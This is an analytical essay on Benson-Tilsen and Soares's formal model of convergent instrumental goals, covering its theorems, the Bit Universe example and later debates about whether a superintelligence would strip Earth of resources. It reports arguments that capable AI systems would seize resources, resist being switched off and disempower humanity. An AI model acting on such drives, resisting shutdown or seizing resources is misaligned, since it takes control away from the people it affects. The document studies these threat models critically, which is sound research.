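# The Benson-Tilsen and Soares resource model of convergent instrumental goals

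## The claim to be formalized and the parts of the model

The resource model of Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares describes mathematically an agent that gathers and spends resources in a universe of separate regions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares wanted to make precise the argument that a capable AI system with almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources, even from regions whose condition doesn't matter to its goal. An aim like this, useful as a means to a wide range of final goals, is called a "convergent instrumental goal". Acquiring energy is the usual example, since a machine that proves theorems and a machine that makes paperclips both need it.

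Benson-Tilsen and Soares published the model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), through a workshop on AI, ethics and society at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, announced the paper in *New paper*, which names Benson-Tilsen as the writer and Soares, then the institute's executive director, as a contributor. In their acknowledgements, they credit the core idea to Benya Fallenstein. They expect their theorems to look trivial to anyone who already finds the argument obvious. Because the theorems are, in their words, "not mathematically difficult", most of what a reader could dispute is in the model's setup.

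### The argument before the mathematics

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the argument its first well-known form. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), published in conference proceedings in February 2008, claims that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These include self-improvement, protecting one's goals from modification, self-protection, and acquiring resources and using them efficiently. Omohundro (2009) illustrated this with a chess robot in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a short conference presentation. A robot that has been switched off can't play chess, so by its own values it should resist being switched off. It should also want space, time, free energy and matter, because more of these helps with almost any goal.

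In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom restated the idea as the "instrumental convergence thesis", which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims because those aims would raise an agent's chance of reaching its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates the claim that certain things would be useful from the claim that agents will pursue them. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, since Thorstad also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. In the model, the second claim follows from the first by definition, as the account of the agent's choice below explains.

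Benson-Tilsen and Soares had particular opponents in mind. The physicist Frank Tipler thinks there is room for everyone. Tipler (2015), in *AI's Will Save Us All*, expects AIs to expand into the rest of the universe, leave the Earth "and never look back". J. Storrs Hall argued in 2007 that powerful AIs would behave ethically in order to gain from trade. Mark Waser argued in 2008 that intelligent behaviour tends towards ethics because cooperation is itself a convergent instrumental goal. Waser (2014), in *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self*, adds that disregard for others works only briefly, until "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches". The psychologist Steven Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, holds that intelligence brings no particular goals with it and that engineers will build in safeguards, as they do with table saws. His example of a goal that might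 run out of control is "commandeering energy", which he assumes a programmer would have put there. Omohundro argues that an AI could develop this goal without anyone programming it in, a possibility Pinker's argument does not seem to address.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares also answer an objection they take from Franco Cortese, that nobody can say anything about what a superintelligent system would do. They reply with another chess example, in which a weak player facing a very strong program cannot predict its next move but can confidently predict who will win. The model is meant to make the second kind of prediction. It gives conditions under which every best plan takes some of a region's resources, but it does not predict how an agent would take them.

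### Regions and actions

A commenter on *Walkthrough of ‘Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals’*, a forum summary of the paper, objected to the summary's statement that the paper had "proven" instrumental convergence. The commenter wrote that a hypothesis about the world can't be proven, but that a theorist can write down a toy model in which something like convergence happens, then ask how sensitive the result is to changes in the model and how relevant the model is to reality. The commenter expected convergence to appear in a wide class of toy models.

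The universe has *n* regions. At each time step region *i* is in some state s_i, out of a finite set S_i of possible states, and the agent chooses for that region an action a_i from a set A_i. A transition function gives the next state:

T_i : A_i × S_i → S_i

The agent's action in a region and the region's present state together determine the region's state one step later. One action, HALT, is available to the agent in every region at every step. The definitions allow a region to change under HALT. If people live in a region, they can go about their business while the agent does nothing, and their habits and reactions are part of T_i.

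T_i does not take the state of neighbouring regions as an input, so smoke, for example, cannot drift from one region into another. T_i is also deterministic: the same action in the same state always has the same result. The agent chooses an action for every region at each step, so its attention is never limited. A real planner with a hundred projects might leave a poor one alone for lack of attention, but this agent would do so only if the project used up resources it needed elsewhere or if it disliked the outcome.

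Benson-Tilsen and Soares wanted to describe an agent that values one part of the universe for itself and another part only for what the agent can extract from it. This requires the parts to be clearly separate, so they assumed that regions are independent. They concede that the assumption is "not entirely realistic", since physics is continuous and has no built-in boundaries between regions.

### Resources

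Resources are a set of items. At time *t* the agent holds a pool R^t and may allocate some of its items to regions, each item to at most one region at a time. If region *i* receives the items R, the agent must choose its action there from A_i(R), a subset of A_i that may be much smaller. HALT is available even with no resources.

Each region then returns a set of items, which depends on what the agent allocated to it, on the action and on the region's state. The new pool is

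R^(t+1) = (items in R^t that the agent did not allocate) ∪ (items that each region returns)

Suppose an agent's pool contains ore, a furnace and a barrel of fuel. The agent keeps the fuel and allocates the ore and the furnace to region 1, where together they make the action "smelt" available. Region 1 returns steel and the furnace, so the new pool contains fuel, steel and the furnace. If the agent had allocated only the ore, the only action available in region 1 would have been to halt.

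Benson-Tilsen and Soares represent a technology, such as the furnace, as an item that lets the agent convert certain input items into output items. The model can represent space travel similarly, by making the agent's actions in a distant region have no effect until it obtains and spends a particular item, such as a probe. Spending the probe gives the agent access to actions that change the region and to any resources the region holds. Space travel is then itself a convergent instrumental goal, because the agent can reshape a new region or use its resources. This representation is somewhat rigid. An item can serve only one region at a time, so a technique behaves like a tool, and an agent that knows how to smelt would need a second copy of that knowledge to smelt in two regions at once.

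Much of the later argument depends on the update rule, under which any resources the agent does not allocate remain available at the next step. They do not decay, and storing them uses up no other resources. If one agent starts with everything a second agent has, plus one extra item, it can copy the second agent's plan, leave the extra item unused, and finish in the same state. A larger pool can therefore never make the best available result worse. Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that resources "can only lead to more freedom of action" and are never detrimental. In the model, this follows from the assumption that resources can be stored without loss, though it sounds like common sense about resources in general.

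Holding resources also provokes no reaction in the model. The unallocated pool is not an input to any region's transition function or to the rule for what a region returns. People in a region therefore cannot notice even an enormous stockpile and act early out of fear, as a country's rivals might when it stockpiles missiles.

The same rule limits what anyone can do to the agent after the fact. Write *h* for the region where humans live, and suppose the agent does something there that they resent. The state of region *h* can record the injury, and the humans can respond there by keeping the items the agent allocated to them and yielding no more. Withholding items may hurt the agent if its plans elsewhere depend on a steady supply from region *h*. But regions affect one another only through the agent's pool, and no region can remove an item that the agent has not placed there. Waser's villagers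 with pitchforks could therefore retaliate only within their own region.

### What the agent wants and how it chooses

The agent's utility function assigns a number to each state of the universe, and the number is a sum with one term per region:

U(s) = U_1(s_1) + U_2(s_2) + … + U_n(s_n)

Because utility is a sum over regions, indifference to a single region is simple to define. An agent is indifferent to region *h* if U_h has the same value for every state of that region, whether a city or bare rock. The sum also means that the agent's preferences about one region cannot depend on the state of another. This excludes an agent that wants exactly one hundred paperclips in total across two regions, however they are divided, because the value of another paperclip in the first region depends on the number in the second.

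The agent applies U only to the final state, reached when it stops with HALT in every region. Delay therefore doesn't itself lower utility. An investment that yields a return after ten thousand steps is as good as one that does so after two, provided the final state is the same, and in their worked example Benson-Tilsen and Soares extend a finished plan by appending further actions to it. Time can still matter indirectly, if a region decays while the agent waits. Intermediate states have no value of their own, so an agent that ruins a region for a thousand steps and restores it at the last one does exactly as well as an agent that never touched it.

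A strategy is a full sequence of actions and resource allocations, and it is feasible if the agent has the resources each step requires. The agent chooses the feasible strategy with the highest utility. If several tie, Benson-Tilsen and Soares do not specify which one it chooses and study the whole set of optimal strategies.

This last definition closes the gap that Thorstad found in Bostrom's thesis. The agent always carries out the best plan, so it takes a resource whenever doing so raises the best attainable utility. If an agent in the model declines to rob a bank although the money would help, its utility function must disfavour the state in which the robbery leaves the bank's region. The agent cannot object to robbery as such, because utility depends on the resulting states and not on how they came about. A modeller could legitimately work around this by removing robbery from the available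 actions or by including a permanent record of the theft in the region's state, but the modeller would have to add this restriction explicitly.

Choosing the best of all feasible strategies also requires the agent to know every transition function and the starting state of every region, and to be able to search through all the plans. It makes no mistakes and runs no experiments. The agent decides from outside the regions, so there is no machine that someone in region *h* could unplug. The *Walkthrough* calls this a "Cartesian boundary", after Descartes's separation of mind from matter.

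### The limits the authors stress

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge and discuss both of these last idealizations. On the first, they write that assuming perfect maximization amounts to assuming an agent that is "more or less omniscient". Real algorithms rely on heuristics and approximations, and the model "is not suited for analyzing the conditions" under which such an algorithm would begin to strip regions of resources. They still think that if a perfect maximizer would find a way to strip a region, a sufficiently powerful system that only approximates maximization would very likely do the same "if it could figure out how to do so". That seems fair, but it leaves open whether a particular system could figure this out, which is most of what one would want to know about it.

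Benson-Tilsen and Soares propose extending the model to agents with bounded rationality, which reason with limited time and knowledge. This could show when a limited agent would start to pursue convergent instrumental goals in dangerous ways. It might also reveal goals that an omniscient agent has no use for, such as gaining more computing power, learning logical facts that are hard to work out, and developing better habits of reasoning.

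The second limit is that the agent sits outside its world, which makes it awkward to model self-preservation, the drive Omohundro illustrated with the chess robot. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest stipulating that if certain regions enter certain states, the agent loses every action that has any effect, which would represent death. To represent computing speed, the agent might be able to act only once in a hundred turns until it acquires the right resources. They call these solutions "somewhat ad hoc". Delay also carries no penalty in the model, so speed would matter only if the regions changed while the agent waited. They nonetheless conclude that powerful AI systems are likely to have incentives to preserve themselves as well as to amass resources. The theorems cover only the incentive to amass resources, and the paper supports the claim about self-preservation with the informal argument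 and a sketch of how one might model it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest two starting points for placing the agent inside its environment. One is Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's "space-time embedded intelligence", in which the environment runs the agent. The other is the "reflective oracles" that Fallenstein and colleagues developed for settings in which powerful agents reason about a world that contains them. Reflective oracles might also help with modeling rivals. The current model has only one agent that makes choices, and any other agent is just part of some region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say the model can handle such cases only if the agent is assumed to have general-purpose methods for predicting the results of its actions, whether or not the region contains another agent trying to predict it.

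## When the agent must take resources from a region it does not value

An agent that is indifferent to a region has no intrinsic reason to change or preserve it. Its actions there depend on what resources the region can supply and whether the agent can use them elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that under certain conditions at least one optimal strategy takes resources from the region (Theorem 1), and that under stronger conditions every optimal strategy does (Theorems 2 and 3).

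### Null actions and cheap lunches

An action in a region is null if the region returns nothing beyond the items the agent allocated to it, and non-null if the region returns at least one new item. Smelting ore in a furnace is non-null because it returns steel, even though the ore is used up. A null action can still be worth taking for its effect inside its own region, as when an agent repaints a wall whose colour it cares about, but it supplies nothing for use elsewhere. Whether an action is non-null does not depend on whether it is moral, so buying a loaf with a coin and stealing the loaf are both non-null.

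A cheap lunch is a plan within one region in which the region returns everything the agent allocated at each step, and returns something more in at least one step. Suppose the region has an orchard and the agent owns a ladder. If the agent allocates the ladder and gets it back along with some apples, it has had a cheap lunch. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that requires no resources, such as picking up apples from the ground without a ladder. Buying a loaf of bread is not a cheap lunch, because the agent does not get its coin back.

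A cheap lunch is compatible with a strategy if, at every step, it needs only resources that the strategy is not using in another region. For example, if the strategy uses a ladder at step five to mend a roof in region 2, a lunch that needs the same ladder at step five is incompatible with it. A free lunch needs no resources, so it is compatible with every strategy.

### When taking costs the agent nothing

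Lemma 1 starts from a feasible strategy that takes only null actions in region *i*, and a compatible cheap lunch in that region. The agent can add the lunch without changing its actions in other regions. The new strategy is still feasible, and it gives the same utility if the agent is indifferent to region *i*.

The proof compares the agent's pool under the two strategies, step by step. The pools start out the same. Suppose that at some step the new pool contains everything in the old one. The agent can then send the other regions what it sent them under the old strategy, and compatibility ensures that the items for the lunch are still available. The other regions return what they returned under the old strategy. Region *i* returns at least what the lunch put in, whereas under the old strategy it returned at most what the agent put in. The new pool therefore still contains everything in the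 old one, and the same reasoning applies at each step through the last. Every other region ends in the same state as under the old strategy, and an indifferent agent does not care about the final state of region *i*.

Theorem 1 follows quickly from Lemma 1. If an optimal strategy is compatible with a cheap lunch in region *i*, then either it already includes a non-null action in that region or Lemma 1 turns it into an equally good strategy that does. So when the agent is indifferent to the region, some optimal strategy takes resources from it. A free lunch is compatible with every optimal strategy, so the result then holds whatever the agent's other preferences are.

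Theorem 1 establishes only a tie between acting on the region and leaving it alone, because the strategy that left it alone is still optimal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe the theorem with suitable care, as showing that it may be very difficult to rule out that the agent will act on the region. Their informal argument a page earlier makes a stronger claim, that the agent will take any action that enlarges its pool of resources "unless it has a specific incentive" not to. Theorem 1 does not establish this, since an agent with no use for the extra resources may take them or leave them.

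### When every optimal strategy takes something

The resources must be useful in other regions to break the tie. Let *u* be the highest utility the agent can reach in all the other regions together without resources from region *i*. Suppose that some plan for those regions would achieve utility above *u* but needs extra resources, and that a compatible cheap lunch in region *i* supplies them in time. Then, by Theorem 2, every optimal strategy of an indifferent agent includes at least one non-null action in region *i*.

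The combined plan, including the lunch, is feasible. It scores more than *u* in the other regions, plus whatever constant the agent assigns to region *i*. A strategy that takes only null actions in region *i* gains no items from it, so the agent could do just as well elsewhere by keeping in its pool whatever it would have sent there. Such a strategy therefore scores at most *u* in the other regions, plus the same constant, and cannot be optimal. The agent need not carry out the particular lunch in the premise because, as Thorstad notes in restating the theorem, another way of drawing on the region might be better.

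In this proof, the cheap lunch only guarantees that the combined plan is feasible. Any other feasible plan that scored above *u* outside region *i* would work as well. The theorem then reduces to the claim that the agent will use some of the region's resources if it can do better with them than without them, which is close to the theorem's own premise. Thorstad calls the results "not especially surprising", which seems right.

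The paper's definition of a cheap lunch is narrower than its intended meaning, though this matters less because the term plays only a small part in the paper. Benson-Tilsen and Soares intend the term to cover actions that "pay for themselves", such as building solar panels, which takes a lot of energy at first but recovers it later. Their definition, however, requires every step to return everything allocated. Suppose an agent allocates three units of energy, uses two to build a panel, and gets back the panel and one unit. That step fails the requirement, however much energy the panel later collects. Most real extraction fails it too, because it burns fuel or wears out tools before it yields anything.

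Lemma 1 does fail here, because the agent may need the two missing units in another region before the panel has replaced them. The conclusion of Theorem 2 still holds, because if the agent has enough resources for the panel and ends up with more than *u* elsewhere, the comparison with strategies that take nothing is unchanged.

Theorem 3 drops the requirement that the agent be completely indifferent to region *i*. Let Δ be the difference between the agent's highest and lowest utility for any state of that region. If the plan for the other regions scores more than *u* + Δ, and the other conditions of Theorem 2 hold, every optimal strategy again includes a non-null action in region *i*. Even if the combined plan leaves the region in the state the agent likes least, and the strategy that takes nothing leaves it in the state the agent likes best, the combined plan has higher total utility because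 its advantage in the other regions is larger than Δ.

### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate their model with the Bit Universe, a world simple enough to work out by hand. Each region is a row of *m* bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. At each step, the agent may burn one bit that is 0 or 1 in each region, which permanently turns the bit into X and gives the agent one unit of energy. The agent may also spend one unit of energy in a region to flip one bit there between 0 and 1. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, with each region's count multiplied by a weight of zero or more.

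A 0 has no value in itself, but burning it yields as much energy as burning a 1. Burning a bit requires no initial energy, so every region with an unburned bit offers a free lunch.

In a small example, there are two regions of four bits and an agent that starts with no energy. Region *h* starts as 1010 and has weight *w*. Region *a* starts as 0000 and has weight 1. Without energy from *h*, the agent must burn one bit of *a* for every bit of *a* that it sets to 1, so it ends with two 1s and two Xs, and *u* = 2. If it burns all four bits of *h*, it has enough energy to set every bit of *a* to 1, and *u* = 4. The table compares these two plans with the other two that matter.

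| What the agent does with *h* | Final *h* | Final *a* | Total utility | *w* = 0.25 | *w* = 0.75 | *w* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it alone | 1010 | 11XX | 2 + 2*w* | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6 |
| Burns every bit | XXXX | 1111 | 4 | **4** | 4 | 4 |
| Burns only the 0s | 1X1X | 111X | 3 + 2*w* | 3.5 | **4.5** | 7 |
| Sets the 0s to 1 | 1111 | 1XXX | 1 + 4*w* | 2 | 4 | **9** |

When *w* is below 0.5, the agent burns the whole of *h*. Between 0.5 and 1 it keeps the two 1s and burns the two 0s. That gives it two units for *a*, and it gets a third 1 there by burning one of the remaining bits to flip the other. Above 1 the energy flows the other way. The agent burns three bits of *a* and spends two of the three units on filling *h* with 1s. All its actions in *h* are then null, since it takes nothing out, yet it has rewritten half the region. (At exactly 0.5 and exactly 1, neighbouring plans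 tie.)

Theorem 3 covers only part of this. The agent's utility for *h* runs from 0, when *h* contains no 1s, to 4*w*, when it contains four, so Δ = 4*w*. The condition is

4 > 2 + 4*w*

which holds only when *w* is below 0.5. But the agent takes from *h* at every weight below 1. The condition is sufficient, then, and not necessary. It misses the middle range because Δ counts the loss of everything the agent could value in *h*, while burning the two 0s destroys no 1s at all. If *h* started as 1111 instead, the condition would be exact: the agent would burn all four bits when *w* was below 0.5 and leave them all alone when it was above.

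The general model also allows utility functions that are not weighted counts of 1s. Suppose the agent assigns the value *V* to the exact state 1010 and 0 to every other state of *h*. Leaving *h* alone now gives 2 + *V*, and changing it gives at most 4, so the agent leaves the region alone if *V* exceeds 2. It also can't burn bits and restore them at the last step, because a burned bit never recovers.

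Benson-Tilsen and Soares also prove a more general result about the Bit Universe. If the agent gives *h* zero weight and every other region positive weight, and at least *m* bits outside *h* start at 0, then every optimal strategy burns all, or all but one, of the bits in *h*. They argue by contradiction, starting from the assumption that an optimal strategy leaves two bits of *h* unburned.

- If some bit outside *h* is still 0 at the end, the agent could have burned one of the two spare bits and used the energy to set that bit to 1. Its utility would have been higher.
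- If no bit outside *h* is 0 at the end, the agent has flipped or burned all of the *m* or more that started that way. Flipping *m* bits takes *m* units of energy, and *h* has supplied at most *m* − 2, so the agent must have burned at least one bit outside *h*. It could have burned a spare bit of *h* instead, and used the other spare bit, if necessary, to set the rescued bit to 1. Again its utility would have been higher.

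The argument depends on an unstated assumption that the agent starts with no stored energy, since an agent with *m* units could flip *m* bits without touching *h*. The exception for one bit is also necessary, because a plan that spares one bit of *h* can score as well as a plan that burns all of it. If *m* is 4 and five equally weighted bits elsewhere start at 0, the agent can burn all of *h* and flip four of the five, or it can burn three bits of *h* and one of the five, then flip the other four. Both plans score 4.

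If an agent gives *h* some positive weight, *h* ends with at most one 0, because with two the agent could burn one to set the other to 1. Which bits it burns is harder to predict, because the choice depends on what other regions contain. To put numbers on an example from the paper, suppose there is a 1 in a region of weight 1 and a 0 in a region of weight 3. The agent burns the 1 to set the 0, and scores 3. If there is also a 0 in a region of weight 2, the agent burns that bit instead, keeps the 1 in the region it values least, and scores 4.

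### From one action to "most agents"

The Bit Universe result is much stronger than the general theorems. Theorems 2 and 3 guarantee only that the agent takes at least one non-null action in the region at some point. Suppose *h* has zero weight and region *a* starts as 1110. The best score is 3 without *h* and 4 with one unit of energy from *h*, so Theorem 2 applies and every optimal strategy burns something in *h*. But the agent has no use for more than one unit, so a strategy that burns one bit of *h* and leaves the other three intact is optimal. To show that the agent strips the region, one must also assume that it can use an amount of resources elsewhere that is large compared with what the region holds. The Bit Universe result meets this condition by requiring at least *m* zeros outside *h*.

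The paper's introduction makes a stronger claim, that under very general assumptions rational agents "will tend to seize all available resources". MIRI, the institute that announced the paper, wrote that the model can illustrate the idea that highly capable agents "nearly always" try to extract resources from regions they are indifferent to, provided the resources are worth more than those used to extract them. MIRI's claim depends heavily on this condition, and the theorems don't measure how often it holds.

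Readers could also overstate the result. Alexander Turner, then a second-year doctoral student in computer science, posted *Walkthrough of ‘Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals’* in 2018. He was surprised to find the convergence hypothesis "proven" and became slightly more worried about the risk from unfriendly AI. When a commenter objected that toy models cannot prove a hypothesis about the world, Turner replied "You're right, thanks", but pointed out that the post had mentioned the proof's assumptions soon after the claim. His sentence about the proof now includes the qualifier "within the confines of a reasonable toy model". The commenter also asked how sensitive the result is to changes in the model. The agent that values 1010 for itself suggests that the result depends heavily on the form of the utility function.

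Benson-Tilsen and Soares present Theorem 3 as a "partial confirmation" of Omohundro's thesis. They say that "most agents" will have a strong incentive to pursue resources of this kind, and that an agent will hold back only if its utility function strongly discourages it from acting on the region. This is interpretation, since each theorem derives what is optimal for a single utility function, and none compares how common different utility functions are. Theorem 1 comes closest to a claim about goals in general, because a free lunch is compatible with any strategy, but it shows only that some optimal strategy takes the lunch.

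A claim about most goals needs a way to weigh goals against one another. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, supplies one by imagining a utility function drawn at random. The draw must not favour any outcome or rule out any utility function in advance. Tarsney also thinks that results can give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of goals and situations if they depend on substantial assumptions about the environment, such as discrete regions and fixed rules for allocating resources. If one drew the agent's values for the states of region *h* at random from a continuous range, they would almost never all be equal, so Theorem 2, which requires exact indifference, would almost never apply. The claim about most goals would then depend almost entirely on how often the gain elsewhere exceeds Δ, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares do not estimate.

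## What the model implies for the region where humans live

The theorems concern regions in general. Benson-Tilsen and Soares introduce humans after working through the Bit Universe, by assuming that they live in region *h* and care about its state. They say the assumption loses no generality, which is true of the label, since any region could be called *h*. Any conclusion about the Earth also needs premises about the planet and the agent's goals, which the proofs don't provide.

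### From region *h* to the Earth

One premise is the physical claim that exploiting region *h* yields more resources than it uses. Sunlight brings each square metre of land roughly 10⁷ joules a day, and the average square metre holds roughly 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in plants and other living matter. That is about ten days of sunlight, and an agent can burn the living matter only once, so for a patient agent most of the planet's energy value is in the sunlight.

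Benson-Tilsen and Soares's other premise is that human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's, and that a maximizer pushes the world into an extreme state. An agent with no preferences about *h* will then strip it of resources whenever that brings a net gain. An agent that does have preferences about *h* will probably interfere heavily to get the state it wants, which is unlikely to be the state people want.

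The physical premise seems safe, since people already live off the surplus. But "whenever that brings a net gain" goes further than Theorem 2, which also requires the agent to have a use for the gain. Preferences about *h* also need not lead to interference, as the example of the agent that valued the exact state 1010 shows. Most of the argument depends on the premise that the agent's values are independent of ours. If they followed ours even roughly, its interference might be welcome. The paper doesn't argue for this premise at any length, but cites earlier work by Bostrom and by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

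### Abundance and trade

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a richer region elsewhere gives an agent no reason to leave the Earth alone, because it can harvest both. Tipler had expected AIs to leave for space because it has so much more to offer. Benson-Tilsen and Soares grant that it might, since computers may be easier to cool there and solar panels in the asteroid belt may collect sunlight more easily. But a defender of Tipler would have to show that stripping the Earth would use more resources than it yields. They find this implausible because humans have so readily drawn a surplus from the biosphere.

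Abundance could still protect *h* in a way that Benson-Tilsen and Soares do not discuss. Every set in the model is finite, so there is a best attainable outcome for the regions outside *h*. If the agent can reach that outcome using only those regions' resources, taking resources from *h* can't improve it, and Theorem 2 does not apply. The agent might still strip *h*, because it has no reason not to. Tipler's hope therefore needs an agent whose goals other regions can satisfy completely. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky (2024) thinks such an agent is unlikely. He argues that if training produces an uncontrolled utility function with a hundred pieces, at least one piece will probably benefit a little from one more unit of energy. Theorem 2 can't confirm or refute this claim, because it does not address which goals training produces.

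Some threats in the later literature don't fit the model because it treats regions as independent. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, points out that an AI that enclosed the Sun in solar collectors would freeze the biosphere without touching it. A modeller could represent this only by drawing *h* large enough to include the Sun. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who replied under the essay, thinks that the by-products of rapid industrialization would wreck the Earth's climate and that this matters much more than the solar collectors. In the model, such pollution couldn't spread into *h* from another region.

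Hall and Waser's argument relied on trade. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that the agent will trade with the people in *h* only while trade brings in more than force would. They think it reasonable to expect that trade will bring in more as long as the agent is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. But they suppose that the agent gains what Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", which lets it rearrange *h* in ways that humans can't prevent, for instance by covering the land with robotic laboratories. If that yields far more than trade, the agent does it, with little regard for whether people can still live there.

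Theorem 2 does not support this last step. It guarantees a non-null action in *h*, and a purchase is a non-null action. An agent that bought everything it needed from humans at a fair price would satisfy the theorem, as would one that dismantled their cities. The agent's choice depends on what each course yields in *h*, which the theorem doesn't constrain. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's answer to Waser is therefore a premise about relative power that is consistent with the model but not implied by it.

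The premise reveals a gap in the economic argument for peace. Comparative advantage means that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make ten hot dogs and 4 hours to make fifteen buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, the totals fall to 25 and 45. But the calculation compares trade only with no trade, and assumes that Sylvania continues to exist. It leaves out what Freedonia could produce on Sylvania's land. Horses could still do useful work after the car arrived, but not always enough to pay for their hay. Soares applies the same reasoning to people, arguing that a sufficiently capable AI stops trading with them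 once it can rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner.

### Would slight concern be enough?

So far the agent has been indifferent to *h*. Theorem 3 also applies to an agent that cares somewhat about *h*, when its gain elsewhere exceeds Δ, the largest difference that the state of *h* can make to its utility. A later dispute among alignment researchers is largely about the sizes of these two quantities, though the participants do not describe it that way.

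Yudkowsky calculates that an AI that had enclosed the Sun would give up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its energy by leaving a hole for the Earth's sunlight, because the Earth covers that fraction of the sky as seen from the Sun. For Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods billionaire, the same fraction of a $170 billion fortune is about $77. Arnault will not give a stranger $77 merely because it is a small part of his wealth, and by the same reasoning an AI that doesn't care about people will not spare them the sunlight. Yudkowsky adds that Arnault could spend $77 on anything he wanted, so whether he spends it depends almost entirely on whether he wants to.

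Christiano agrees that sparing humans would take only a tiny share of an AI's resources, but draws the opposite conclusion. In his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, he guesses that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Even a very weak preference about humans, for or against, would outweigh so small a gain. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving the environment or on honouring gods they don't believe in. Christiano sees no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI wouldn't care about humans at all.

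Even a slight concern for what happens on Earth can be enough to make Theorem 3 inapplicable. Suppose the agent's utility outside *h* is proportional to the energy it collects, on a scale where the Sun's whole output is worth 1. The Earth's sunlight is then worth 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the theorem applies only if Δ, the difference in the agent's utility between the best and worst possible Earth, is smaller than that. If that difference matters to the agent as much as a billionth of the Sun's output, Δ is 10⁻⁹, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent takes anything. This gives Christiano's view only limited support, because an agent the theorem doesn't cover may still take whatever it doesn't value in *h*, as the Bit Universe agent did with the 0s.

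Δ also measures only how much the agent cares, not what it cares about. Soares told Christiano that he considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans. But he expects such an AI to build an optimized facsimile of humanity, much as people who set out to preserve nature might go on to remove the suffering of wild animals and change the rest to suit their taste. In the model, such an agent's utility for *h* is highest in a state that contains no actual people, so raising Δ gives it more reason to replace them. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that making an AI care even slightly, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is nearly as hard as the whole alignment problem.

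*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a later forum essay, takes a position between the two. In the outcome it treats as likely, AIs that give slight weight to human welfare keep people alive on modest resources but leave them no say over the rest of the future. In the model, such an AI leaves *h* alone and takes everything else.

Christiano estimated a roughly 50% chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths, mostly for reasons other than indifference to humans. AI systems at war with one another might have to seize resources from humans quickly to win, a weak system might kill people because it had no other way to be safe from them, and some systems might prefer to turn the Earth into something else, such as one giant data centre. Only the last of these reasons fits naturally in a model with a single all-powerful agent.

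Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, names two ways in which concern could fall short. In "catastrophic underweighting", an agent attaches far too little disvalue to some kinds of human disempowerment, so Δ is too small. In "rapid swamping", it values some other goal so highly that achievable progress on it outweighs the harm, which makes the gain elsewhere too large. Thorstad thinks neither kind of extreme misalignment follows from the modest errors researchers have observed in trained systems.

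### Thorstad's objections

In the 2024 paper, Thorstad raises five objections to using this model as evidence of a threat to humanity. Thorstad thinks the argument must show that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue certain goals far enough to disempower humanity permanently. For agents that care about *h*, the model shows only that they will sometimes move resources out of it, as any government does with its own regions. A catastrophe also requires that the agent have an option that drains enough from *h* to disempower humanity, and that it prefer this option to the alternatives. Thorstad calls this "premise shifting" because an argument about which goals agents pursue has become an argument about how they make trade-offs, a subject moral philosophers have already written about extensively.

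Benson-Tilsen and Soares can fairly reply that some of their opponents expected even an indifferent AI to leave people alone, and that the result, though unsurprising, is enough to answer them. Thorstad accepts the result for an indifferent AI, and remarks that someone who cares little for the welfare of coffee beans will grind them every morning. But the paper also refers to "most agents", and there the objection seems right, because one non-null action in *h* falls far short of permanent disempowerment.

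The "wise fool" problem is that theorists imagine an agent clever enough to defeat humanity but too crude to understand or act on the reasons not to. Thorstad asks why a superintelligence would have preferences as simple as those in the Bit Universe. An agent with more sophisticated preferences could adopt any of the ways philosophers have devised for resisting terrible trade-offs.

Part of this does not apply to the model. Theorems 2 and 3 hold however intricate the agent's utility for the other regions is, and Theorem 3 allows an equally intricate utility for *h*. The agent can also predict everything that will happen in *h*, including every protest, but this affects its choice only if its utility function gives weight to what happens there. An agent can consistently know what people want and not care about it. Thorstad can still ask whether a system that came to understand so much would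 end up with motives so detached from what it understood, a question to which the model assumes an answer.

Thorstad objects that the model ignores designers, who choose an agent's goals. Designers could give *h* a large weight, and resources would then flow into the human region from the others. But a large weight protects only the states of *h* that the agent's goals reward. In the earlier example with weight 2, the agent put a lot of energy into *h* and changed 1010 to 1111, which does not help residents who preferred 1010. Thorstad replies that the paper does not show that machine preferences would be independent of human ones or that human preferences are too complicated for a machine to model. This is correct, and it is probably the most damaging of the five objections, because the argument relies on independence to conclude that people would be worse off when the agent changes *h*.

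Thorstad's remedy also looks safer than it should, partly because his restatement of the model adds up utility over every time step, whereas Benson-Tilsen and Soares count only the final state. So in the original model, even a large weight does not stop the agent from ruining *h* and restoring it at the end. Under Thorstad's sum, every step that *h* spent in ruins would lower the plan's score.

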